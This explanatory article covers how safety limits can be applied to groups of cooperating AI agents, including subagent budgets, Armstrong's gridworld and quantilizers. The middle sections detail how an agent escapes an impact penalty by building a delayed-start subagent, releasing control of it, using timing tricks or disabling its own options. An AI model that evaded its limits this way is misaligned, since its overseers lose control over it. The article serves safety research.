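# Treating cooperating AI processes as one agent for safety limits

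## What is counted, and who is counted together

Safety limits on an AI system cap what it may use or do, such as how much money it may spend, how many actions it may take, and how often it may rewrite its own code. The simplest approach is to apply each limit to one running program. But an AI system can start other programs that work for it, and systems started by different people can work together. A cap on each program then sets no firm limit on what they do in total. Treating cooperating AI processes as one agent means applying a single limit to the whole group. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described the problem early, using a toy grid world where a second agent escapes the limit on the first. It had become a practical problem by July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another together attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

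### Agents, subagents and agent trees

An agent is a process (a running program) that chooses actions towards a goal. In current software, that usually means a language model run in a loop with tools. The model gets a task, picks a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the output, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or builds to do part of its work. Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, compares subagents to browser tabs, where a user can follow a tangent while the main page stays open. Each subagent receives a task, does the work by itself and returns only the result.

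An agent tree consists of a first agent, its subagents, their subagents and so on. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to delegate, each node of the tree is one agent working on one task. The root agent works on the original task, and each agent's children work on the subtasks it delegates. Agents lower in the tree are not necessarily weaker than those above them. In the system that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes, every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can also start subagents of its own.

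One reason to build such trees is that several agents can work at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical run. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan and starts subagents, usually three to five in parallel, each with its own part of the job. The subagents search the web, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent combines the reports and either starts more subagents or stops. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the answers by dividing up the work, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed.

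Another reason is that a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a long job fills that space with search results and error logs. OpenAI's *Subagents*, in its documentation for the coding agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for the problem of noisy output burying useful information. A subagent normally starts with a fresh window, and the clutter from its work stays there. Developers can also give each subagent its own tools. OpenAI suggests a code review with three subagents: one that can read the code but not change it, one that looks for bugs, and one that checks the documentation.

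In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and the usual unit for billing.) Anthropic thinks the extra tokens account for most of the benefit, because a tree of agents can put more tokens into a problem than one agent can. So a tree does better largely by using more tokens, which a limit would ration.

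The user does not necessarily decide how large the tree of agents grows, either. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tested models on accounting tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B did so in only 12 to 13%. The paper attributes the heavy delegation to the models' preferences because it found no performance gains that would explain it.

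### The same tree under three kinds of limit

Take a cap of 100 actions for each agent. Suppose that every parent may start four subagents and that the tree may grow two levels below the first agent. There is then one first agent, with four subagents under it and sixteen more under those:

$$1 + 4 + 16 = 21 \text{ agents}, \qquad 21 \times 100 = 2{,}100 \text{ permitted actions.}$$

No agent has exceeded its limit, but someone watching only the first agent's counter would see at most 100 of the 2,100 actions. Agents that the first agent did not start directly took 1,600 of the actions.

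In general, let $L$ be the limit on each agent, $k$ the number of subagents that each parent starts, and $d$ the number of levels below the first agent. Level $i$ of the tree holds $k^i$ agents, and adding up the levels from $0$ to $d$ gives a total allowance of

$$L \cdot \frac{k^{d+1} - 1}{k - 1}$$

for any $k$ above 1. (With $k = 1$ the tree is a chain, and the total is just $L(d+1)$.) The total grows in proportion to $L$ but exponentially in $d$. A third level takes the example from 2,100 actions to 8,500, so halving every agent's limit would not make up for letting the tree grow one level deeper.

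$k$ is the total number of subagents that a parent starts in its lifetime. A rule that only four may run at once does not limit $k$ to four, because the parent can start a fifth when the first one finishes. If the only limit on $k$ is that starting a subagent uses one action, each agent in the upper levels can start 100 others, and two levels of subagents are enough for 10,101 agents and 1,010,100 actions. Developers cap depth for this sort of reason. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* has a default depth limit of three. Codex allows one level of subagents by default, and OpenAI warns that a higher setting can lead to "repeated fan-out", where fan-out means one agent starting many others.

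These limits are separate, so each process has its own full allowance. Under a shared budget, all members of the group draw on one allowance. The 21 agents in the example would have 100 actions among them, fewer than five each on average. Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the software company's agent tool, justifies its choice of "one shared pot" on the grounds that, with an allowance for each agent, a run could multiply its maximum spending by N by starting N subagents. Sharing also has drawbacks. Because the pot is first come, first served, one subagent that keeps repeating a failed search can empty it before the others have done anything useful. The counter must also process requests one at a time, or two agents can both see the last remaining action and both take it.

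In a split budget, each subagent's allowance comes out of its parent's. The first agent might keep 20 of its 100 actions and give 20 to each of its four subagents. Each subagent can then delegate only from its own 20, for instance by keeping four and giving four to each of four further subagents.

| | First agent may use | Each of the 4 subagents may use | Each of the 16 below them may use | Whole tree may use |
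|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Shared budget | whatever is left of 100 | whatever is left of 100 | whatever is left of 100 | 100 |
| Split budget | 20 | 4 (and 16 to give away) | 4 | 100 |

Under a split budget, starting more agents makes each share smaller and leaves the total alone. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, writes the rule as an inequality. If a parent $v$ holds a balance $B_v$, spends $s_v$ of it on its own actions and passes $B_u$ to each child $u$, then

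$$s_v + \sum_u B_u \le B_v.$$

Every sum that leaves a parent arrives at a child, so the transfers cancel when the inequalities are added up over the tree. All the agents together therefore spend no more than the first agent had. This property is called conservation, and a shared budget also has it as long as the counter is accurate.

The weakness of splitting is that someone has to guess the shares in advance. One subagent may finish with 15 actions unused while another runs out halfway through a task. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness (the software around a model that runs its loop and supplies its tools), addresses this by treating the allowance as a loan. A parent cannot lend more than it has left, and when a subagent retires, the loan returns to the parent.

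### Three questions for any limit

Anyone who sets a limit on a group of processes has to decide what to count, which processes belong to the group, and who keeps the count. The cases in later sections differ on all three, and an answer that works for one limit may be useless for another.

Tokens, money and actions can be added across agents, so two agents that take ten actions each have taken twenty. Risk does not add up this way. If two agents each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19% if the chances are independent and 10% if they fail only on the same occasions. The sum, 20%, is only an upper bound. Access does not add up either, since an agent that can read private mail and an agent that can post online may together leak the mail, which neither could do alone.

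One tree can also need more than one count, each covering a different set of its agents. Wang separates computing, which every subagent uses, from the authority to do something irreversible, which only a few subagents need. A subagent that drafts a software patch in a sealed test environment uses up computing, but Wang's scheme deducts from the risk budget only when an agent asks to install the patch on a live system.

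A group is any set of processes that a rule counts as one, whether or not they form a tree. The membership test is the rule that determines which processes belong to a group, and there are four main candidates for it.

Under the descent test, an agent belongs to the group if the first agent started it, directly or through other agents. A club that allows each member four guests applies this test if it counts guests of guests toward the member's limit.

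Control depends on who can direct or stop whom. A builder is responsible for everyone who takes her orders on the site, including workers she did not hire but an agency sent that morning.

Parties that have agreed on a joint plan are counted together, even if none of them commands the rest. Suppose a box office sells two tickets per person, and four friends queue separately to buy eight tickets for their group. Each friend keeps to the limit, but it fails because they are acting as one buyer.

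A common-ownership rule adds together whatever belongs to one person or company. Deposit insurance, for example, protects a customer's total savings at a bank up to a single limit, however many accounts she has there.

For a simple agent tree on one person's computer, the four tests tend to pick out the same processes. In messier cases they can pick out different ones. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a good example. A householder in 2030 lets a Claude agent speed up her internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult an outside service that runs on GPT-7, a cluster of small Qwen agents probes the router, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because the agents used a defence contractor's network at some point. How many AI actors were there?

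Grouping by descent would put the first Claude and its copies together, eighteen in all, along with anything the copies started, but would exclude the GPT-7 service. Grouping by control would add the Qwen agents if a Claude was directing them, which is unclear from the story. Grouping by agreement would also include the GPT-7 service, since it worked with the Claudes on the new settings. Grouping by common ownership would put the householder's Claude with her Alexa and again exclude the GPT-7 service.

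Arbel and colleagues would group agents by their goals rather than by any of these criteria. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them separately. If both are content whenever either gets her way, punishing one achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues grant that goals are hard to observe, since two copies of a model can behave alike but have different goals. Descent, control, agreement and ownership can serve as proxies. They may track shared goals only roughly, but they leave checkable evidence, such as a record of which process started which.

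An agent can be left to do its own counting. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the instructions of its research system, such as one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each for a comparison. The rules were meant to prevent waste, and they may be good enough for that, but the lead agent both applies them and benefits from applying them loosely. *L3M* has the harness do the counting instead. When a parent asks to start a subagent, the harness looks up the parent's permissions in its own ledger and refuses any request that exceeds them. However, the bound on the budget covers only one batch of loans at a time, not the whole tree.

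A harness can easily apply the descent test, because it starts the processes and can record each one's parent. The agreement test is harder for it to apply. If two agents run on different companies' machines and begin to cooperate through a public website, they appear in separate ledgers as unrelated process trees, each within its budget.

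## Stuart Armstrong's gridworld: limits that a second agent escapes

An agent can also get helpers that no harness records. In a 2015 blog post, Armstrong considered an AI whose designers limit it to a fixed number of computer cycles, a processor's basic steps. The AI can use some of its cycles to build a subagent without that limit and leave the rest of the job to it.

Extending the limit to every subagent would require a definition of "subagent", which Armstrong argued is almost impossible to give. A copy of the program on another machine clearly counts, but the AI could also set up a corporation that pursues its goal, persuade a human to do the work, or scatter code over many computers so that no single piece looks like an agent. A definition that covers most of these cases may not help much, because the limit gives the AI a reason to build whatever the definition leaves out.

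In February 2020, Armstrong worked through the problem on a small grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The limit was an impact penalty, which takes reward away from an agent for changing the world.

### The grid and the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, motivate such penalties with an agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path. The agent's reward depends only on speed, so it walks into the vase. A penalty for disturbing the room gives it a reason to go around, and the designers do not have to list every object that it should leave alone. The agent's total reward at each step is

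$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $d$ measures how far the actual state of the world is from a baseline state $s'$. Designers choose the measure and the baseline separately, and a subagent can exploit either choice.

On Armstrong's grid, a robot $A$ moves one square per turn or does nothing, an action written $\varnothing$. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button in the east, which gives a reward $R_0$ of 1 the first time this happens. Next to $A$ are three pieces that it can assemble into a second robot, the subagent $SA$, which can do everything $A$ can.

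There is also a red button, with a reward $R$ that pays 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The designers do not want $A$ to collect $R$. They use it to measure $A$'s power, by calculating how much of $R$ the robot could get if it dropped its task and went for the red button. This quantity is the attainable utility of $R$, written $V^A_R$. Rewards lose value with delay, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each turn, so a robot $d$ turns away from the red button has

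$$V^A_R = \gamma^{d}.$$

$A$ starts eight turns away from the button. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its attainable utility is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ at the start and 0.9 when it stands next to the button.

Alexander Turner and colleagues had proposed penalising changes in attainable utility, normally for a set of auxiliary rewards rather than just one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on their method, justifies this on the grounds that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on what the designers care about. For instance, an agent that takes over a power station becomes better at pursuing almost any goal, so the penalty would discourage the takeover even if nobody had thought to mention power stations.

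### Building the subagent for free

The designers still need a baseline. One option is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline can create a perverse incentive, which they call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline on every later turn. The agent therefore does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

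They therefore preferred a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last turn only. The agent is penalized once for each change, and undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. Researchers still use this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it partly because an agent that does nothing gets no penalty.

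Armstrong's subagent exploits exactly this property. If $A$ does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are the same, and the penalty is zero regardless of what $SA$ is doing at the time. Once $SA$ exists, $A$ can stand still for ever while $SA$ does the job. Only a penalty during construction could prevent this, and $A$ avoids one as follows:

1. $A$ assembles the body of $SA$ without its legs. $A$ is on the same square whether it works or pauses, so it is equally far from the red button either way and $V^A_R$ does not change.
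2. $A$ programs $SA$ to do nothing for two turns and after that to follow any policy $A$ likes. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The fastest way for $A$ to reach $R$ is still to walk to the red button itself.
3. $A$ attaches the legs and switches $SA$ on. During its two idle turns $SA$ can neither help $A$ to the red button nor get in its way, so $V^A_R$ is again the same.
4. $A$ does nothing from then on. Two turns later, $SA$ is free of any restriction.

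The general recipe is to make $SA$'s behaviour depend on what $A$ does. The penalty that Turner and colleagues use for an action $a$ in state $s$ is, leaving out a scaling factor,

$$\sum_{R} \left| Q_R(s, a) - Q_R(s, \varnothing) \right|,$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the amount of $R$ that the agent would get if it took action $a$ and then pursued $R$ as well as it could. Let $a$ be the action of building $SA$, and let $SA$'s program tell it to take itself apart if $A$ ever starts to pursue one of the rewards $R$. In the imagined future where $A$ builds $SA$ and then pursues $R$, there is soon no $SA$, so $A$ gets as much as if it had built nothing. Every term of the sum is zero. In the actual future, $A$ never pursues $R$ and $SA$ never takes itself apart.

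Krakovna and colleagues already knew that the simple stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, for example, the vase is still intact one turn later. To fix this, they ran both the actual state and the baseline state forward, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compared the two futures. These inaction rollouts would show the vase breaking.

A commenter on Armstrong's companion post, *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, argued that designers could catch a subagent by picking auxiliary rewards that any subagent was bound to trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Armstrong answered that this would require identifying subagents in general, a problem "which I feel is unsolvable". The commenter disagreed, saying that the designers would only have to recognise the starting state.

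The commenter seems right on that point, but Armstrong also argued that a penalty for building $SA$ deters $A$ only if it is larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. A clever subagent can fine-tune the auxiliary rewards much better than $A$ can by itself, so building one might be the way to get anything done with the smallest penalty. The two agreed that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when $A$ creates $SA$.

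### The short corridor

The inaction baseline is harder to escape. Nothing on the grid moves unless a robot moves it, so the baseline is always the starting state, where $V^A_R = \gamma^8$. Armstrong begins with a penalty on gains in power only:

$$D = \max\left(0,\; V^A_R(s_t) - \gamma^8\right).$$

$A$ incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight squares from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes by the red one, so if the penalty has enough weight, $A$ does better to take a long winding corridor. That route takes 28 turns and yields a reward of $\gamma^{28}$, or about 0.05 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

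$SA$ can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns. If $A$ needs $N$ turns to build $SA$, the reward is $\gamma^{9+N}$, which is higher than the reward for the long route whenever $N$ is below 19. If building takes five turns, the reward is $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$, more than four times the reward for the long route.

When $SA$ is on the square next to the red button, it can press the button in one move. But the penalty depends on what $A$ could do, and $A$ is still eight turns away, so the penalty is zero. If $A$ had walked down the corridor to that square itself, its penalty would have been $0.9 - 0.43 = 0.47$ before weighting.

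A designer who treated the two robots as one agent would calculate what they could do together. Let $v_R(\pi_A, \pi_{SA})$ be the amount of $R$ that results if $A$ follows the policy $\pi_A$ and $SA$ follows $\pi_{SA}$. Let $\sigma(\pi_A)$ be the policy with which $SA$, as programmed, responds to $\pi_A$. Then

$$V^A_R = \max_{\pi_A} v_R(\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)), \qquad V^{A,SA}_R = \max_{\pi_A,\, \pi_{SA}} v_R(\pi_A, \pi_{SA}).$$

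The value for the pair is never lower than the value for $A$ alone, because the pair can choose any policy for $SA$, including the programmed one. It can be much higher, as in the corridor, where $V^A_R$ is $\gamma^8$ and $V^{A,SA}_R$ is $\gamma$. So a cap on $A$'s power does not cap the pair's power. Armstrong would have liked to cap the pair's power directly, but the formula for it requires a definition of $SA$.

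$SA$ does not escape every limit. If the red button were in the middle of the corridor, $SA$ would have to step on it. $A$ could then obtain $R$ by waiting, so $V^A_R$ would rise as $SA$ approached, and $A$ would be penalized. The designers wanted to keep $A$ from becoming able to press the red button, but they get only a rule that nobody presses it, which is much weaker if the worry was about power. In an earlier version of the example, the penalty was also meant to stop $A$ from gaining the ability to teleport. Under the inaction baseline, $SA$ can still gain that ability, although $A$ cannot.

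### Giving up control

The escape works only if $SA$ can disobey. Suppose $SA$ is next to the red button and $A$ can shout "go south!" and have $SA$ obey. $A$ is then one turn away from $R$, $V^A_R$ rises to $\gamma$, and the penalty applies. Armstrong argues that if $A$ has total control over $SA$, then $SA$'s actions are really $A$'s actions. To escape, $A$ must give $SA$ a program that $A$ cannot easily change later, and must do so early, since a half-built robot that $A$ could still reprogram might already add to $A$'s power. Naiff and Goel (2023) list the same condition in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact penalties, where they say that the subagent must be outside the agent's control when it begins to act.

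Control has the opposite effect when the penalty is for losing power. In another version of the grid, $A$ starts 15 turns from the red button and has to give its legs to $SA$. If $SA$ is independent, $A$ can no longer get to the button, so its attainable utility falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero and it incurs a penalty. If $SA$ obeys orders, $A$ incurs no penalty because it could still have $SA$ press the button, even though it never gives the order.

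Turner and colleagues penalise changes in both directions, so $A$ needs a subagent that obeys to just the right degree. In Armstrong's solution for the original distance of eight turns, $SA$ stays within eight squares of the red button and, if $A$ orders it to go there, always takes exactly eight turns. He compares this to spending his cash so that he has little on him, while carrying a bank card that would always let him withdraw more.

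This is a problem for a membership test based on control. An agent can remove a subagent from the group by releasing it, and a limit on the group gives the agent a reason to do so. The released subagent still has the goal the agent gave it, and it is harder to call back, because pressing a stop button on the agent would not stop it.

$A$ arguably controlled $SA$ when it wrote the program, but if that makes $A$ answerable for $SA$, it is answerable for everything it ever set in motion. Armstrong points out that $SA$ does not need to be an agent at all, because it only has to go straight down the corridor, and a rolling boulder can do that. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to go south makes no sense, because its momentum fixes its path. $SA$'s program fixes $SA$'s path just as firmly, so $A$ would be as answerable for the boulder as for $SA$. This is a descent test with no obvious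 place to stop, and no harness logs the boulders an agent sets rolling or the humans it persuades.

One reader of Armstrong's gridworld post doubted that a short formula could replace the complicated rules people have developed for deciding who is responsible. The reader gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son, Carl, breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things. The legal tests of control for financial traders are part of the same set of rules.

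### Which penalties survive

Armstrong applied the analysis to three measures. Attainable utility is the one from the grid. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. Twenty billion questions, an older proposal of his own, compares a very long list of facts about the world with what they would have been without the AI. His results, merged into one table, are these:

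| Measure | What it penalises | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | changes in facts about the world | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | losses in what the agent can reach | yes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility | gains and losses in the agent's power | probably | yes | mostly |

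Under the stepwise baseline every measure fails, because the agent can always do nothing. Under the inaction baseline, relative reachability still works because it penalises only losses. If $A$ alone has enough power to avoid the penalty, then so do $A$ and $SA$ together. The part of attainable utility that penalises losses still works for the same reason, but the part that penalises gains mostly fails. Armstrong remarked that for low impact it would have been better if the penalty on gains had worked and the penalty on losses had failed.

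The table includes "probably" because Armstrong proved only part of the claim. He showed that a suitably programmed subagent need not trigger the penalty once it exists, but he had no general proof that an agent can always build one without triggering it. With hundreds of auxiliary rewards, $A$ and $SA$ would have to satisfy hundreds of constraints at once. He argued that a human had already found ways to do it on a small grid, that nobody had shown it to be impossible elsewhere, and that a superintelligent agent would have far more options. That seems a fair reason to distrust the penalty for a superintelligent agent, but it is weaker evidence about agents of ordinary ability.

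Armstrong also found that $A$ does not need a subagent. The penalty depends on what $A$ could do in future, so $A$ can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, if $A$ disables its ability to turn while walking, it can go straight down the short corridor past the red button without ever being able to step on it. $V^A_R$ does not rise, and $A$ reaches the blue button in nine turns without a second robot. A perfect membership test would not have prevented this. The penalty fails because it measures what an agent could do, which the agent can change, and a subagent is one convenient way to exploit that.

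Turner thought the problem did not need a theory of responsibility, which he called a "red herring" in reply to the reader with the story about Carl. Armstrong's trick keeps $A$'s measured ability to get $R$ constant while its ability to get $R_0$ rises sharply. So Turner proposed replacing $R$ in the penalty with $R_0$, the agent's own goal, and penalising increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. A subagent that kept this ability down would defeat the purpose of building it.

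Armstrong answered with a timing trick. Suppose $A$ needs $N$ turns to build $SA$. It programs $SA$ to hold $A$ back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start on the goal at once if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn are then worth the same to $A$, so building incurs no penalty. After that, $A$ does nothing, as before.

Turner granted that this problem had survived all his other improvements. He took that as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the rest, but he would have been surprised if it proved insurmountable. People had declared his approach finished several times before, and each time the fault was a design choice he could change. He basically agreed with Armstrong that the problem stems from an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, and he wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to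 do so.

### Measuring effects instead of counting agents

Twenty billion questions survives under the inaction baseline for a different reason from relative reachability. It contains no reference to what any agent could do. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine that the signal that switches on the AI passes through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. The designers choose a huge number of variables, for example the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $F_w$ is the list of their values in a possible world $w$, the penalty is

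$$\max_w \left| P(F_w \mid X) - P(F_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

In other words, the AI should make no list of values much more likely or much less likely by being switched on.

This measure does not need a definition of a subagent, because it compares the actual world with one in which the AI never ran, and that world also lacks everything the AI would have built or set in motion. If a subagent, a boulder or a persuaded human moves the Shanghai index, the change counts the same as if the AI had made it directly. Changes that result from an AI disabling its own steering count in the same way.

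The designers have to choose the variables instead, and Armstrong and Levinstein think a superintelligent AI would require millions if not billions of them. The designers can't avoid this choice by measuring physical change alone. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, killing every human is a trivial change in comparison. A list of variables that ranks people above planets already contains a good part of human values, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary to specify.

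The penalty also does not respond to power the agent has not used yet, so an AI or its subagent can build up the means to change everything while all the variables stay where they are. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could control the world and set the variables to any values. They hope to include so many variables that an AI cannot gain that much power without disturbing some of them. The measure also depends on the inaction baseline, which brings back the incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

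Impact measures are also hard to apply outside a toy world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that they require someone to observe the state of the environment, which is impossible to do in full for an agent that works on the open internet. One way to cope is to track only part of the environment. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing the risk of an agent's actions, covers only outside systems named in a contract, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. The scheme charges for an action if it changes one of these systems compared with doing nothing and the agent cannot undo the change instantly at no cost. It does not charge for reasoning or generating text.

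A short list like this is practical, but the definition compares the two cases only one step ahead. Suppose an agent starts a subagent that waits a moment before sending its first email. The launch changes nothing on the list at the next step, so it carries no penalty under this definition, much like the launch of $SA$ with its two idle turns. The email does carry a penalty, provided the subagent's actions pass through the same system.

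Even with a perfect list, measuring effects does not solve the counting problem when people start several AIs separately. Suppose two AIs with different owners have agreed to crash a market, each ready to do it if the other fails. The market still crashes in an imagined baseline where only one of them is switched off, so neither AI makes a difference by itself and neither is penalized. The crash appears as an effect only if the baseline leaves out both AIs, and to build that baseline the designers must already know that the two are cooperating. Armstrong and Levinstein note a related problem, which is that people whose AI failed to start would probably try again, putting an AI into the baseline world after all.

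## Quantilizers: counting decisions across several processes

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent searches for a good action, whereas an impact penalty judges the agent by its effects on the world. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It puts a mathematical bound on expected harm without requiring designers to specify what the harm might be. But the bound covers only one decision. It can weaken very fast as decisions accumulate, whether one process makes them all or several processes make one each.

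### The guarantee for one decision

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market. The most profitable action it can find may well be one that nobody thought to forbid. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns each action a probability, such as how likely a human trader would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility (here, profit), keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random. With $q = 0.1$, it draws from the top tenth of what human traders do. With $q = 1$ it imitates them, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

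*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very probably fine, even though nobody has inspected it. Someone who picks the "best" apple by a flawed measure might get the rotten one every time.

Let $p(a)$ be the base probability of an action $a$, and $p_q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so it multiplies each of their probabilities by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1. The rest get zero. (An action on the boundary gets part of its share.) For every action, then,

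$$p_q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of an action, which the designers may be unable to measure or even describe. The expected cost is

$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution would. If human traders take some disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 100,000. An action with a base probability of 0.1 or more can become certain.

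The proof requires costs to be non-negative. If ordinary actions often do great harm and often do great good, the two may balance out under the base distribution, but a quantilizer can keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Taylor saw this as a real possibility because small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences.

She also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gets more expected utility. If a rule gave some action more than $1/q$ times its base probability, the bound would fail when all the cost was on that action. So every rule with the guarantee must keep each action's probability at or below that cap. Within the cap, expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions are filled first, which is what a quantilizer does.

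The guarantee also partly covers delegation. An agent that only wants a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, much as Armstrong's robot built an unrestricted helper. MIRI notes that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. That assumption is reasonable for human traders, who rarely build maximizers. But current software routinely starts subagents, so delegation would be common in a base distribution drawn from the runs of current agents, and the safety of the whole system would depend on how the subagents choose their actions.

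### What happens over N decisions

Suppose a group makes $N$ decisions, each by a $q$-quantilizer with its own random draw. If the cost of each decision depends on that decision alone, the total cost is a sum of $N$ terms. The bound applies to each term separately, so the factor for the total is still $1/q$. For example, if a human trader's decisions each do a dollar of damage on average, a thousand of them have an expected cost of $1,000. A thousand decisions by 0.1-quantilizers have an expected cost of at most $10,000, whether one agent makes them all or a hundred agents make ten each.

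When a guarantee weakens as agents make more decisions, a safety limit can count those decisions. Error allowances for self-modification work in a similar way. Like token counts, decision counts can be added up across a group of agents. A cap on turns in agent software is a rough version of this limit.

Harm that requires a combination of decisions is much worse. The probability of a particular sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step can bring in its own factor of $1/q$:

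$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_q(a_i) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(a_i).$$

Taylor illustrates this with an AI that buys or sells one Google share every minute. The base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. With $q = 0.5$, the AI can choose the option it ranks higher every minute, so it can write the source code of a hostile AI. Assuming that harm adds up over trades would wrongly imply that the AI is at most twice as dangerous as a coin flip. A million AIs that each made one trade could write the same file.

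The file example is far-fetched, but chess provides an ordinary one. If a program draws every move from the best tenth of what club players would play, none of its moves will be strange. Over forty moves, though, it may well play a game that no club player could, which is why someone would want such a program for chess.

For a smaller example, suppose a plant has five backup pumps and an agent for each. Human operators switch each pump off for maintenance on one night in 100, independently of the others, and the plant floods only if all five are off on the same night. The base probability of a flood is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ per night, or about once in 27 million years.

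Each agent is a 0.1-quantilizer that tries to save electricity, so switching its pump off ranks near the top of its options. Each may do this with probability up to $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$, so the probability of a flood rises to as much as $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$, about once in 274 years, although no agent has broken its own guarantee. The result would be the same if one agent ran all five pumps and made five separate decisions.

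Suppose the designers quantilize once over joint plans, where a plan specifies what all five agents do that night. The plan "all off" has a base probability of $10^{-10}$. The cap now applies to the plan as a whole, so its probability is at most $10^{-9}$, or once in 2.7 million years.

The gap depends on how many decisions the harm is divided among. In every row below, the harm has a base probability of $10^{-10}$, and $q$ is 0.1.

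| Decisions needed for the harm | Base probability of each | Upper limit with separate choices | Upper limit with one joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | 0.01 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | $10^{-9}$ |

In the last row, humans take each step a tenth of the time, but ten separate quantilizers may take all ten steps with certainty. A group can reach these limits only if the harmful actions rank near the top for every member. Agents with unrelated goals would rarely meet that condition, but agents working towards the same goal might.

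Even $(1/q)^N$ is too optimistic if the agents do not draw their random numbers independently. Five copies of the same program with the same random seed could all switch off on the same nights, which could raise the probability of a flood to 0.1. Common origin is therefore a useful test for which agents to count as one, since agents that share an origin are the most likely to share a seed.

### Why not always choose jointly?

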